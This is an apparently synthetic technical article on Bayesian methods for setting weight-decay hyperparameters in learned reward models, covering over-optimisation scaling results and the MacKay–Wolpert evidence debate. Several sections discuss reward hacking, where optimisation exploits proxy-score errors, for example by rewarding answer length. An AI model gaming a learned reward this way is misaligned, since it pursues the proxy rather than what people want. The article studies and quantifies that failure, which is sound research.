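# Bayesian treatment of regularisation hyperparameters in learned reward models

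## Reward models, over-optimisation and the settings that control regularisation

A reward model is a learned function that scores the outputs of another system, most often a language model's answers to prompts. Developers usually fit it to human judgements about which of two outputs is better, then use its scores to select outputs or to train the system that produces them. A reward model has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen outside the fitting process. Several of them control regularisation, which limits how far the model's weights can move to match the data. The best known is the strength of weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero.

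In Bayesian statistics, a regularisation setting describes a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. Researchers can fix the setting at the value that makes the observed data most probable, average over all plausible values, or hold that the choice matters little because the errors that optimisation exploits lie outside the model. The disagreement matters in practice because human comparisons are expensive and developers optimise heavily against the scores derived from them.

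### From comparisons to scores

The standard link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write x for an output together with its prompt, and r(x) for its score. The model sets the probability that a rater prefers x₁ to x₂ at

P(x₁ ≻ x₂) = σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A lead of one unit gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two units gives 88%. For a dataset D of M comparisons, with xᵢ⁺ the preferred and xᵢ⁻ the rejected output, the log-likelihood is

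log p(D | r) = Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ⁻)),

and a maximum-likelihood fit picks the r that makes this sum largest. Only differences enter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, fitted neural networks in this way to comparisons of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots. They also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since the plain model implies that raters almost never err when the score difference is large. Real labels are noisy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

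### Optimising against the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which needs no further training. The language model produces n outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers commonly measure the strength of this selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original one. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats (natural-log units) at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000.

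Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy. The usual objective rewards a high expected score and charges for divergence from a reference policy π₀:

maximise over π: E[r̂(x)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here r̂ is the learned score and τ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from π₀. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the closed-form solution π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r̂(x)/τ). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) inverts this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fits the policy directly to the comparisons. The exponential makes the optimised policy sensitive to errors in r̂. If r̂ overrates one output by 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the optimised policy produces that output about 150 times too often relative to outputs with correct scores.

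### Proxy and gold

Over-optimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy reward (the learned score) while the gold reward (a reference score that stands for the true objective) stalls or falls. Measuring it with human raters would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, optimised against each proxy, and tracked the gold score throughout.

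With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed two simple curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this form using runs with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000. One of their prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer with the highest proxy score was a sponge when n was 10, but a sentence about tornadoes when n was 100. The proxy scored the tornado sentence far higher than the sponge answer, while the gold model scored it far lower. Individual prompts follow the average curve only loosely.

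Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores held up longer. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved results, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning acted like early stopping, ending the run sooner on the same curve of gold reward against divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their other settings.

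Gao and colleagues interpret the curves using the taxonomy in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). In regressional Goodhart, a high proxy score is partly due to noise, so the gold score is lower than the proxy score suggests, but if the noise is Gaussian, the gold score still rises with stronger selection. In extremal Goodhart, selection moves the outputs into a region where the learned relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Because the gold scores fell, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, but they did not test this interpretation separately. Their gold model also shares its architecture with the proxies, so the design probably understates errors that come from a proxy having the wrong form. It also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want.

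### How far a given amount of data can go

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model every possible output has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation s, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the outputs admissible. With M comparisons and a KL budget K, the expected gain of any policy over the reference policy is at most

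s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The logarithm arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M outputs. About 2pM of these suit the prompt, and the best of that many Gaussian draws lies roughly √(2 log 2pM) standard deviations above the mean. The data carry no information about any other outputs. A matching construction achieves gains of the same order, so achievable gains grow as √min(log M, K), whether the labels are exact or noisy. The KL budget K should therefore grow in proportion to log M.

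Within this model, the ceiling applies to every method of using the comparisons, so no treatment of hyperparameters can raise it. A better treatment can only bring the reward model closer to the ceiling or prevent losses when the optimiser goes too far. The matching construction scores each output by its posterior mean under a prior whose variance is known, so it does not address the problem of learning the prior.

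Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxy with exact labels and best-of-n, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a linear fit in √M and 57.1% for one in M. For the 4-billion-parameter proxy, the fit in √log M explained 97.2%.

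The exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. Each fit rests on ten trained models, and for the smallest proxy plain log M fits about as well (99.0%). With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, the fits dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M fitted slightly better at the smallest size. Aouad and colleagues also located each peak using the gold reward, which a developer with only a proxy cannot do. Still, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. Data will stay thin over most of the space that an optimiser can reach, so reward estimates there have to rely on the prior.

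### Weight decay as a prior

The algebra is clearest for a linear reward, r(x) = φ(x)·w, where φ(x) is a list of features of the output and w a list of weights. Neural reward models often end in a layer of this form, although they learn the features too. Suppose that before seeing data each weight has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/α. The number α is the prior precision. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution of the weights after the data:

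p(w | D, α) = p(D | w) · p(w | α) / p(D | α).

With Δᵢ = φ(xᵢ⁺) − φ(xᵢ⁻) for the difference in features within a pair, the logarithm is

log p(w | D, α) = Σᵢ log σ(w·Δᵢ) − (α/2)‖w‖² + constant.

The sum is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood. The second term is the quadratic penalty that weight decay applies, so training with it to convergence gives the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) combines the same prior with Gaussian noise on the labels, which gives an exact formula for the posterior. The posterior under the Bradley–Terry likelihood has no such formula, so researchers have to approximate it.

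Training scripts usually average the loss over the M comparisons, in which case the penalty coefficient in the script is α/M rather than α. Keeping that coefficient fixed while collecting ten times as much data therefore raises α tenfold.

A second caution is that the link between weight decay and a Gaussian prior depends on the optimiser. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that under plain stochastic gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to a quadratic penalty whose coefficient is the decay rate divided by the learning rate. Under adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescale the gradient of each weight, no single penalty coefficient reproduces weight decay. If the rescaling stayed fixed, weight decay would amount to a Gaussian prior with a separate precision for every weight, tighter where past gradients were large. *Correction of Decoupled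 Weight Decay* (2025) starts from the same distinction. For a large neural reward model, treating weight decay as a Gaussian prior is only a useful approximation.

### Three ways to set α

The denominator in Bayes' rule has a name of its own. The evidence, or marginal likelihood, is the probability of the data given α with the weights integrated out:

p(D | α) = ∫ p(D | w) · p(w | α) dw.

The evidence is low when α is very large, because the prior forces all scores towards zero and the model predicts every comparison at even odds. It is also low when α is very small, because the prior spreads over extreme reward functions, few of which agree with the observed choices. A hyper-prior p(α) is a probability distribution over α. A conventional choice for scale parameters is a density proportional to one over the parameter, which is flat on a logarithmic scale. Lecture notes from the University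 of Cambridge derive it from the requirement that a change of units should make no difference.

The first way to set α relies on validation data. The developer holds out some comparisons V, fits weights ŵ(α) to the rest at several values of α, and keeps the value that predicts V best:

α̂ = argmax over α of log p(V | ŵ(α)).

Type II maximum likelihood, also called empirical Bayes, needs no held-out set and maximises the evidence:

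α̂ = argmax over α of p(D | α).

Hierarchical Bayes keeps every value of α and weights its predictions by how plausible the data make it:

p(r | D) = ∫ p(r | D, α) · p(α | D) dα, with p(α | D) ∝ p(D | α) · p(α).

Validation and type II maximum likelihood both end in a plug-in prediction, one that uses a single α as if it were known.

In practice, developers set regularisation largely by validation and habit. Christiano and colleagues adjusted their penalty until the validation loss was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. More recent developers mostly regularise by limiting the length of training, which also limits how far the weights move from their starting values. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on training reward models from binary feedback, reports training its Bradley–Terry models for one pass over the data, because they tend to overfit after that, and tuning only the learning rate.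 In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, a second pass helped in some configurations and a third brought no strong benefit. Aouad and colleagues used validation data to choose the learning rate and kept weight decay at 10⁻³.

Validation on held-out comparisons has a known weakness, because these comparisons resemble the training comparisons rather than the outputs of an optimised policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied the effect using language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges, with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on held-out story pairs at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained against judges that answered directly reached a higher peak gold rating. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method,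 so reasoning may not be the cause. Still, the result shows that a reward model with higher held-out accuracy can be worse to optimise against.

### Where the choice matters most

The influence of α varies from one direction of weight space to another. Let λ measure how sharply the comparisons constrain the weights in a given direction; formally, it is an eigenvalue of the curvature of the negative log-likelihood. MacKay, in *Hyperparameters*, works with the ratio λ/(λ + α). In a linear model with Gaussian noise, this ratio is the share of the data's own estimate that survives the prior, and the posterior variance is 1/(λ + α). An invented example with two directions and two values of α gives a sense of the sizes:

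| Direction | Share kept, α = 0.01 | Share kept, α = 1 | Posterior s.d., α = 0.01 | Posterior s.d., α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered (λ = 100) | 99.99% | 99.0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Thinly covered (λ = 0.1) | 90.9% | 9.1% | 3.02 | 0.95 |

A hundredfold change in α hardly affects the estimated weight or its uncertainty where data are plentiful. In the direction where data are scarce, it changes the weight by a factor of ten and the uncertainty by a factor of three. Held-out comparisons barely reveal this difference, because they also vary little in that direction.

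*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes reward hacking as a distribution shift in which optimisation queries the proxy where preference data constrain it poorly. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length far beyond the range that raters saw. In the linear model, such a policy multiplies an uncertain weight by an unusually large feature, and α determines how much of the resulting score remains. Type II maximum likelihood and hierarchical Bayes must both infer α from the directions the comparisons cover and apply it to the rest, on the assumption that one prior describes them all.

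## The case for optimising the hyperparameters

Supporters of type II maximum likelihood argue that a few well-covered directions are often enough to narrow α to a small range. Predictions made with the single best α then barely differ from predictions averaged over every plausible α.

The argument comes from image processing, where Steve Gull made it in a chapter of *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Methods* (1989). Reconstructing a picture from blurred, noisy data also needs a regulariser, whose strength α controls how far the picture may depart from a default image. Researchers usually adjusted α until the squared misfit, in units of the noise, equalled the number of data points. Gull objected that this rule fits the data too loosely, because a flexible model always absorbs some of the noise. And where most of the data are noise, as in radio astronomy, almost any reasonable α satisfies the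 rule. Gull instead treated α as another unknown, integrated over all possible pictures, and took the most probable value of α. MacKay applied the method to curve fitting in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) and to neural networks in a companion paper.

### Three levels of inference

MacKay's version, the evidence framework, applies Bayes' rule three times. H stands for everything the developer takes as fixed, such as the features, the form of the prior and the noise model.

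1. Infer the weights for a given α: p(w | D, α, H) = p(D | w, H) · p(w | α, H) / p(D | α, H).
2. Infer α: p(α | D, H) ∝ p(D | α, H) · p(α | H).
3. Compare models: p(H | D) ∝ p(D | H) · p(H).

The denominator in Bayes' rule at each level of inference becomes the likelihood at the next. The evidence p(D | α, H) is only a normalising constant when the developer fits the weights, but it contains all the information the data provide about α.

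Maximising the evidence favours a looser prior only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh a penalty for its width. If the posterior for a single weight has one narrow peak, the evidence is roughly the best-fit likelihood multiplied by the ratio of the posterior width to the prior width. MacKay calls this ratio the Occam factor. If the data narrow the weight to a range of 0.1, the Occam factor is 0.1 for a prior of width 1 and 0.001 for a prior of width 100. The looser prior would need a best-fit likelihood a hundred times higher to have the same evidence.

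Type II maximum likelihood is an approximation to hierarchical Bayes, in which the prior is the whole family of Gaussians, one for each α, mixed according to the hyper-prior. If p(α | D) has one sharp peak, and the posterior for w changes slowly across it, the Gaussian at the peak can stand in for the average over the family. Because the real prior is the mixture, optimising α only looks like choosing the prior after seeing the data, a resemblance that MacKay admits made him uneasy at first. I. J. Good, who gave the method its name, also saw it as an approximation to hierarchical Bayes. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) argue against the shortcut in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, but accept that it works well when the evidence has a sharp peak.

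There is also a purely predictive reason to maximise the evidence. By the product rule,

log p(D | α) = Σᵢ log p(Dᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁, α).

Each term measures how well the model predicts one comparison from the comparisons before it. As Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone (2024) point out in *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning*, the α with the highest evidence therefore gives the best overall predictions across the sequence.

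### The equation for α

For a linear model with Gaussian noise, the integral over the weights is exact. Take axes along the eigenvectors of the curvature, so that direction a has its own λₐ. Write k for the number of weights and ŵ for the most probable weights at a given α. Apart from a constant,

log p(D | α) = log p(D | ŵ) − (α/2)‖ŵ‖² − ½ Σₐ log(λₐ + α) + (k/2) log α.

The first term measures the fit, and the other three make up the logarithm of the Occam factor. To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to α. The change in ŵ contributes nothing, because ŵ already maximises the sum of the first two terms. That leaves

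−½‖ŵ‖² − ½ Σₐ 1/(λₐ + α) + k/(2α) = 0.

Multiplying by 2α and rearranging gives

1/α = Σₐ ŵₐ² / γ, with γ = Σₐ λₐ/(λₐ + α).

The quantity γ is the number of well-determined parameters. A direction adds nearly 1 to the sum if the comparisons determine it well and nearly 0 if they barely constrain it. In the earlier example with λ = 100 and λ = 0.1, setting α = 1 gives γ = 0.99 + 0.09 = 1.08, so the data determine only about one of the model's two weights.

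The equation estimates the prior variance 1/α like an ordinary variance, by averaging the squared weights, except that it sums over all k weights and divides by only γ. The regulariser has set the other k − γ weights to roughly zero, so they carry no information about the spread. MacKay compares the correction to the two standard-deviation buttons on a calculator, one of which divides by N and the other by N − 1.

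Both sides of the equation depend on α, so the usual procedure is to fit ŵ at the current α, compute γ, reset α to γ/‖ŵ‖², and repeat until α settles. This loop was long regarded as a useful heuristic, until Li, Mao and colleagues justified it formally in *On Hyper-Parameter Estimation in Empirical Bayes*. For preference data the equation holds only approximately, because the Bradley–Terry likelihood is not Gaussian and λ has to be computed from its curvature at ŵ. The logistic function fixes the noise level, so α is the only constant to set.

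The same calculation shows how well the data determine α. The second derivative of the log evidence with respect to log α is about −γ/2, so log α has a posterior standard deviation of about √(2/γ). At γ = 3 the standard deviation is 0.8, so α is uncertain by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It falls to 0.2 at γ = 50 and to 0.05 at γ = 800.

Gull tried the method on a blurred photograph of 128 × 128 pixels. The data determined about 790 of the image's 16,384 degrees of freedom and fixed α to better than one decibel, a factor of about 1.26. MacKay fitted a curve with 60 basis functions to 37 noisy points and obtained α = 2.5, with a one-standard-deviation interval from 1.3 to 5.0. Choosing α by test error was less precise. The values of α that gave the lowest error on MacKay's two test sets, each more than twice the size of the fitted data, were further apart than the width of that interval.

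### Wolpert's objection

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute asked why anyone should approximate an integral that has an exact answer. Wolpert, in *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks* (1993), averaged the Gaussian prior over all positive values of α with equal weight and obtained

p(w) ∝ ‖w‖^−(k+2).

A hyper-prior that is flat in log α gives the exponent −k instead. The formula is the same for every data set and needs no numerical work, whereas the evidence procedure has to estimate α again for each one.

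Wolpert also rejected the idea that the evidence lets data choose between priors. The averaged prior does not depend on the data, so somebody has still chosen it subjectively. The averaged prior also cannot have the Gaussian form that the evidence procedure uses, unless the hyper-prior puts all its probability on one value of α.

Another objection was to the weights that the evidence procedure returns. The averaged prior is infinite at w = 0, so when the noise level is known, the most probable weights are exactly zero whatever the data. Wolpert called this a silly answer and blamed the hyper-prior, but it follows from the assumptions. Any nonzero weights that the procedure returns are then, in Wolpert's phrase, "in toto, approximation error". Putting a high ceiling on α makes the peak finite, but the most probable weights are still very close to zero.

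Wolpert also found the experiments unconvincing. In MacKay's curve-fitting example, test error hardly changed while α ranged over three orders of magnitude around 2.5, so a good test error was weak support for the method. In the neural-network paper, the evidence at first did not track test error, and MacKay changed the model after looking at the test set. Wolpert asked why held-out data reliable enough to guide the choice of model should not also be used to set α.

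The criticism of the tests is fair. If test error barely changes with α, a developer who only wants to predict more data of the same kind doesn't need a precise value, but the tests cannot show that maximising the evidence gave the right one. This also weakens Wolpert's alternative, cross-validation, which chooses α by comparing errors on held-out data, because those errors would barely differ.

### Integrating first and then maximising

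In his reply, MacKay accepts that the averaged prior is exact, but argues that a probability density over thousands of weights is of little use until someone turns it into predictions. Wolpert had not described how to do this, so MacKay took a method based on suggestions by Buntine and Weigend, which finds the peak of the averaged posterior and fits a Gaussian around it. He calls this the MAP (maximum a posteriori) method. Both approaches therefore use a Gaussian approximation, but the evidence framework integrates over the weights w and maximises over the hyperparameter α, while the MAP method does the reverse.

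The averaged prior acts on the weights much as weight decay does. With a hyper-prior flat in log α, the gradient of its logarithm is −(k/‖w‖²)·w, which is the pull of a Gaussian prior with

1/α_eff = Σₐ wₐ² / k.

This is the evidence equation with k in place of γ. The two methods agree when the data determine every weight, but differ when many weights are undetermined.

MacKay's example concerns widgets, each with an unknown property called its wibble. Measurements of the wibbles have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The wibbles come from a Gaussian with mean zero and unknown variance 1/α. The hyper-prior on their standard deviation is flat on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. Four widgets give readings of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8.

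Every λ equals 1 here, so γ = 4/(1 + α) and each estimate is the reading divided by 1 + α. The squared readings sum to 36.16, so the evidence equation reduces to α = 4/(36.16 − 4) = 0.124. The MAP method gives α = 0.145, and its estimates are almost the same.

In the second scenario, someone mentions four more unmeasured widgets in a box next door. This gives no information about the first four. In the evidence equation, each new widget has λ = 0 and adds nothing to γ or to the sum of squares, so α does not change. In the MAP equation, however, k rises from 4 to 8.

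| | Four measured widgets | Four measured and four unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence framework: α | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Estimates for the measured widgets | ±2.8, ±2.5 | ±2.8, ±2.5 |
| Error bar on each of these | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| MAP method: α | 0.145 | 79.2 |
| Estimates for the measured widgets | ±2.8, ±2.4 | ±0.040, ±0.035 |
| Error bar on each of these | 0.9 | 0.11 |

For a widget that measured 3.2, the MAP method now gives an estimate of 0.04 with an error bar of 0.11. It gives the same error bar for the four widgets in the box, whereas the evidence framework gives them an error bar of 2.8. The exact value of the effective α, 79.2, depends on the hyper-prior. With eight widgets, the effective α near w = 0 is about four fifths of the largest value the hyper-prior allows, here 100, so raising that limit tenfold would raise it to nearly 800.

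A less extreme failure is also possible. With eight widgets, the averaged posterior has a second, lower peak at α ≈ 0.49, where the first widget's estimate is 2.1. An optimiser that starts near the data could stop there, with about four times the regularisation that the evidence framework gives. With six unmeasured widgets instead of four, only the peak near zero remains.

MacKay argues that the example is typical of problems with both well-determined and poorly determined parameters. Rotating the axes mixes the two kinds, which hides the structure but does not change the result. Similarly, in neural networks, removing weights that the regulariser has already set to zero should not change the best weight decay for the rest, but under the MAP method it does. Wolpert had noticed the same dependence on the number of weights, but he considered it a sensible trade-off because he thought the penalty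 should count for more when there are more weights.

### Why the peak misleads

The explanation is that, in many dimensions, most of the volume lies far from the centre. In 1,000 dimensions, 90% of the volume of a ball of radius 1 lies within 0.0023 of its surface. For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each of those dimensions, nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell about 31.6 from the centre. The density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷ times the density in the shell, but the region around the centre is so small that it contains almost no probability.

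If the standard deviations of two such Gaussians differ by 1%, their shells nearly coincide, but the narrower one is about 20,000 times as dense at the centre. Averaging a prior over α mixes Gaussians of many widths, and the narrowest ones dominate the density at the centre even if they hold little of the probability. Maximising over w therefore finds the narrowest prior the hyper-prior allows.

In the widget example, whether this effect overwhelms the data depends on the number of weights. Going from α = 0.124 to α = 79.2 multiplies the height of the prior at its centre by about 400,000 with four weights, and by about 170 billion with eight. Moving the estimates from their fitted values to zero reduces the likelihood by a factor of about 60 million. This reduction outweighs the increase in the prior with four weights, so the peak stays near the data, but with eight the increase is larger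 and the peak moves to zero.

The difference between the most probable weights and typical weights clears up part of the dispute. Wolpert derived sufficient conditions for the evidence approximation. For a Gaussian prior, they require k/‖w‖² to lie within the peak of the evidence for every w with appreciable posterior density. The most probable weights do not meet this condition, because their squared length is ‖ŵ‖² = γ/α. But MacKay proved that weights drawn at random from the posterior at the best α have an average squared length of exactly k/α, so typical draws, which hold nearly all the probability, do meet it. With eight widgets, the squared length averages about 64 for random draws but is only 29 for the most probable weights.

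Wolpert wanted the approximate and exact posteriors to agree in density at every plausible w. MacKay conceded that they do not, and asked only that they agree in their predictions of one or a few quantities at a time. MacKay's standard is more useful for a reward model, because developers use the scores, not the density of the whole weight vector. Wolpert and Strauss later derived, in *What Bayes Has to Say About the Evidence Procedure*, lower bounds on how far the evidence procedure's answers differ from those of hierarchical Bayes for many quantities, and these bounds were often large. MacKay (1999), in *Comparison of Approximate Methods for Handling Hyperparameters*, maintained that the predictive error is negligible under straightforward conditions.

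### How large is the predictive error?

MacKay's theorem makes that claim precise for any linear function of the weights, y = g·w. In a linear reward model, y is an output's score if g is its list of features, or the difference between two outputs' scores if g is the difference between their features. The theorem compares the plug-in distribution of y, which uses only the best α, with the exact distribution, which averages over α. It assumes that the model is linear with Gaussian noise and that the posterior for log α has a single Gaussian peak with variance of order 1/γ.

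For nearly every g, the errors in the mean and spread of y are at most of order 1/√γ relative to the standard deviation of y. The exception is when g points along the estimated weight vector ŵ, where the plug-in variance is too small.

The reason is that α controls the overall length of ŵ. When log α rises by one unit, each weight changes at the rate −ŵₐ·α/(λₐ + α). All the weights shrink together, so uncertainty about α becomes uncertainty about their common scale. Functions of w that are insensitive to the common scale hardly notice. MacKay measures the size of the effect by

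nₑ = Σₐ 4λₐα/(λₐ + α)²,

which roughly counts the directions where λ is close to α. Directions with much larger λ do not shrink when α changes, and directions with much smaller λ have weights near zero already. MacKay's theorem gives the error along ŵ as of order √(nₑ/γ) and the concluding discussion gives nₑ/γ, but on either version it need not vanish if nₑ grows along with γ.

The correction is simple. The variance of y becomes

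σ_y² = Σₐ gₐ²/(λₐ + α) + (2/γ) · (Σₐ gₐŵₐ · α/(λₐ + α))².

The first sum is the usual plug-in variance. The second term multiplies the variance of log α, which is 2/γ, by the squared sensitivity of y to log α. With this term, the error falls to order 1/γ in every direction. For the four measured widgets, it raises the standard deviation along ŵ from 0.94 to 1.04 and does not change it in the perpendicular directions. A 10% correction is modest, but optimising for high scores favours outputs whose features align with ŵ. A later section covers the consequences.

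### When the approximation holds

The first requirement is that γ be large enough. MacKay suggests that a value as small as 3 is often sufficient, because predictions often change little when α changes by up to a factor of e. This rule of thumb is least safe for outputs that depend on directions the data covers thinly, where α has the most influence. When γ is too small, MacKay advises keeping α as an explicit variable and integrating over it last.

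A developer who gives each group of weights its own α also needs a separate γ for each group. In the extreme case of one α per weight, no γ can exceed 1, so the formula gives each log α a standard deviation of at least 1.4. Rizzelli and colleagues treat this as a special case. If a weight's true value is zero, the prior density at zero grows without limit as the prior variance shrinks, and their main result on the accuracy of the approximation does not apply.

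Outside such cases, they show that as data accumulate, the estimated hyperparameter approaches the value that gives the true weights the highest prior density. For a single α, that value is k/‖w‖² at the true w. They also show that the plug-in posterior approaches the posterior based on this ideal value faster than either approaches the usual large-sample Gaussian. Rousseau and Szabo (2015), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the empirical Bayes posteriors associated to maximum marginal likelihood*, found that hierarchical Bayes and the plug-in concentrate around the truth at the same rate. *Empirical Bayes for Data Integration* (2025) cautions that in high dimensions, plugging in and integrating out can give noticeably different answers. These theorems describe what happens as data grow, but preference data cover many directions of a reward model only thinly.

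The second requirement is that the data should not grossly contradict the model. MacKay proposes checking whether the result in each direction has roughly the size that the best α predicts. The evidence can have two peaks if features that vary a lot among the comparisons turn out to have little effect on raters, while features that hardly vary appear to have a large effect. One peak is at a large α, which explains the large effects as noise, and the other is at a small α, which explains the small effects as coincidence. MacKay conjectured that data which pass the check produce only one peak. Evaluating the evidence over a range of α would show whether there is a second.

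The evidence can have no peak when the data are very noisy. In the widget example α = 4/(S − 4), where S is the sum of the squared readings, so α goes to infinity when the readings are no larger than the noise. The same could happen in a reward model if the preference labels are close to coin flips, and the fitted scores would then all be equal.

When these requirements are met, the plug-in approximates hierarchical Bayes well, but both can still be wrong. In Gull's photograph example, the method determined α precisely and estimated the noise level correctly, yet the reconstruction had visible ripples from over-fitting. Gull traced them to the default image, a uniform grey far from the real picture. Fitting the real structure had required an α too low to suppress the noise. The remedy was a prior that allowed for correlation between nearby pixels. MacKay concludes more generally that when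 maximising the evidence gives a poor α, the developer should suspect the model.

### Using an averaged prior as a training penalty

The dispute has a direct consequence for anyone training a reward model. Wolpert's formula looks like a convenient way to avoid tuning weight decay: average the prior over α and add its negative logarithm to the loss. With a hyper-prior flat in log α, the loss becomes

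−Σᵢ log σ(w·Δᵢ) + (k/2) log ‖w‖².

The code no longer contains α, and the penalty has a respectable Bayesian derivation. But if the developer trains to a minimum and keeps that one set of weights, they are still using the MAP method, with all its faults. The loss falls without limit as w approaches zero, where the reward model gives every output the same score. A common choice, a Gamma hyper-prior with shape a and rate b, changes the penalty to (a + k/2) · log(b + ‖w‖²/2). This keeps the loss finite at w = 0, but the penalty still gets stronger as the number of weights, k, grows.

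Suppose a final layer has 4,096 weights and the comparisons determine about 50 of them. At the weights the evidence framework would choose, the averaged penalty pulls toward zero about 82 times as hard (4,096/50) as the framework's own weight decay. The weights then shrink, which strengthens the pull further. Adding another 4,096 features that never differ within a pair would double the pull at any given w, although those features add no information. A Gaussian fitted at the resulting peak would also have narrow error bars in directions that no comparison covers, so a developer who relied on them would be most confident in the scores that the data support least.

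MacKay generally advises integrating over as many variables as possible. A reward model has far more weights than hyperparameters, so a developer who can integrate over only one of the two should integrate over the weights and maximise over the hyperparameters. In a linear Gaussian model with α fixed at its best value, using only the most probable weights gives the same predicted scores as integrating over the weights, because the most probable weights are also the average weights. A developer who does not want to commit to one α can fit the model at several values, weight each by its evidence and hyper-prior, and average the predictions.

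## The case for averaging over the hyperparameters

The argument for hierarchical Bayes is that, under the rules of probability, a developer who doesn't know α should integrate over it like any other unknown. Using only the best value ignores uncertainty about α, which tends to make the error bars too narrow. This matters most when the reward model is trained on few comparisons.

### The averaged prediction

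Let y be a score, or the difference between two scores. For a fixed α, the linear Gaussian model gives y a normal distribution with mean μ(α) and variance v(α). Integrating over α gives

p(y | D) = ∫ N(y | μ(α), v(α)) · p(α | D) dα.

This is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each α, and is not itself Gaussian. Its mean is the average of μ(α) over p(α | D). For the variance, write E for that average, note that the expected value of y² is E[v(α) + μ(α)²], and subtract the squared mean:

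Var(y | D) = E[v(α)] + Var[μ(α)].

The first term, the mean of the variances, is the uncertainty that would remain on average if α were known. The second, the variance of the means, measures how much the prediction varies with α. A plug-in prediction replaces the first term with v(α̂) and drops the second. MacKay's correction to the plug-in variance approximates the second term.

In the earlier example with two directions, suppose the data alone give a weight estimate of 5 in each direction, and that α = 0.01 and α = 1 are equally probable. The plug-in method uses α = 0.1, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.

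| Direction | Plug-in mean | Plug-in s.d. | Averaged mean | Mean of variances | Variance of means | Averaged s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered (λ = 100) | 5.00 | 0.100 | 4.97 | 0.010 | 0.0006 | 0.103 |
| Thinly covered (λ = 0.1) | 2.50 | 2.24 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 4.18 | 3.03 |

Both methods predict 2.5 in the thinly covered direction, but averaging widens the standard deviation by 36% there, compared with 3% in the well-covered direction.

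### From a Gamma hyper-prior to heavy tails

Averaging also changes the shape of the prior. Give α a Gamma hyper-prior with shape a and rate b, whose density is proportional to α^(a−1) · e^(−bα). The Gaussian prior for a single weight contributes √α · e^(−αw²/2), so

p(w) ∝ ∫ α^(a−1/2) · e^(−α(b + w²/2)) dα ∝ (b + w²/2)^−(a+1/2).

This is a Student-t distribution with 2a degrees of freedom and scale √(b/a). Its tails fall as a power of w, much more slowly than a Gaussian's. With a = b = 1.5, the weight lies more than 5 units from zero with probability 1.5%, compared with about one in 1.7 million for a Gaussian of the same scale. If a and b grow together, the hyper-prior narrows to a single value of α and the distribution approaches a Gaussian.

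The two priors also shrink weights differently. A Gaussian prior pulls a weight towards zero with force αw, which grows with the weight. The Student-t prior pulls with force (2a + 1)·w/(2b + w²), which fades for large weights. It therefore barely shrinks large effects that the data support. However, its heavy tails cause problems when a developer penalises uncertainty, as a later section explains.

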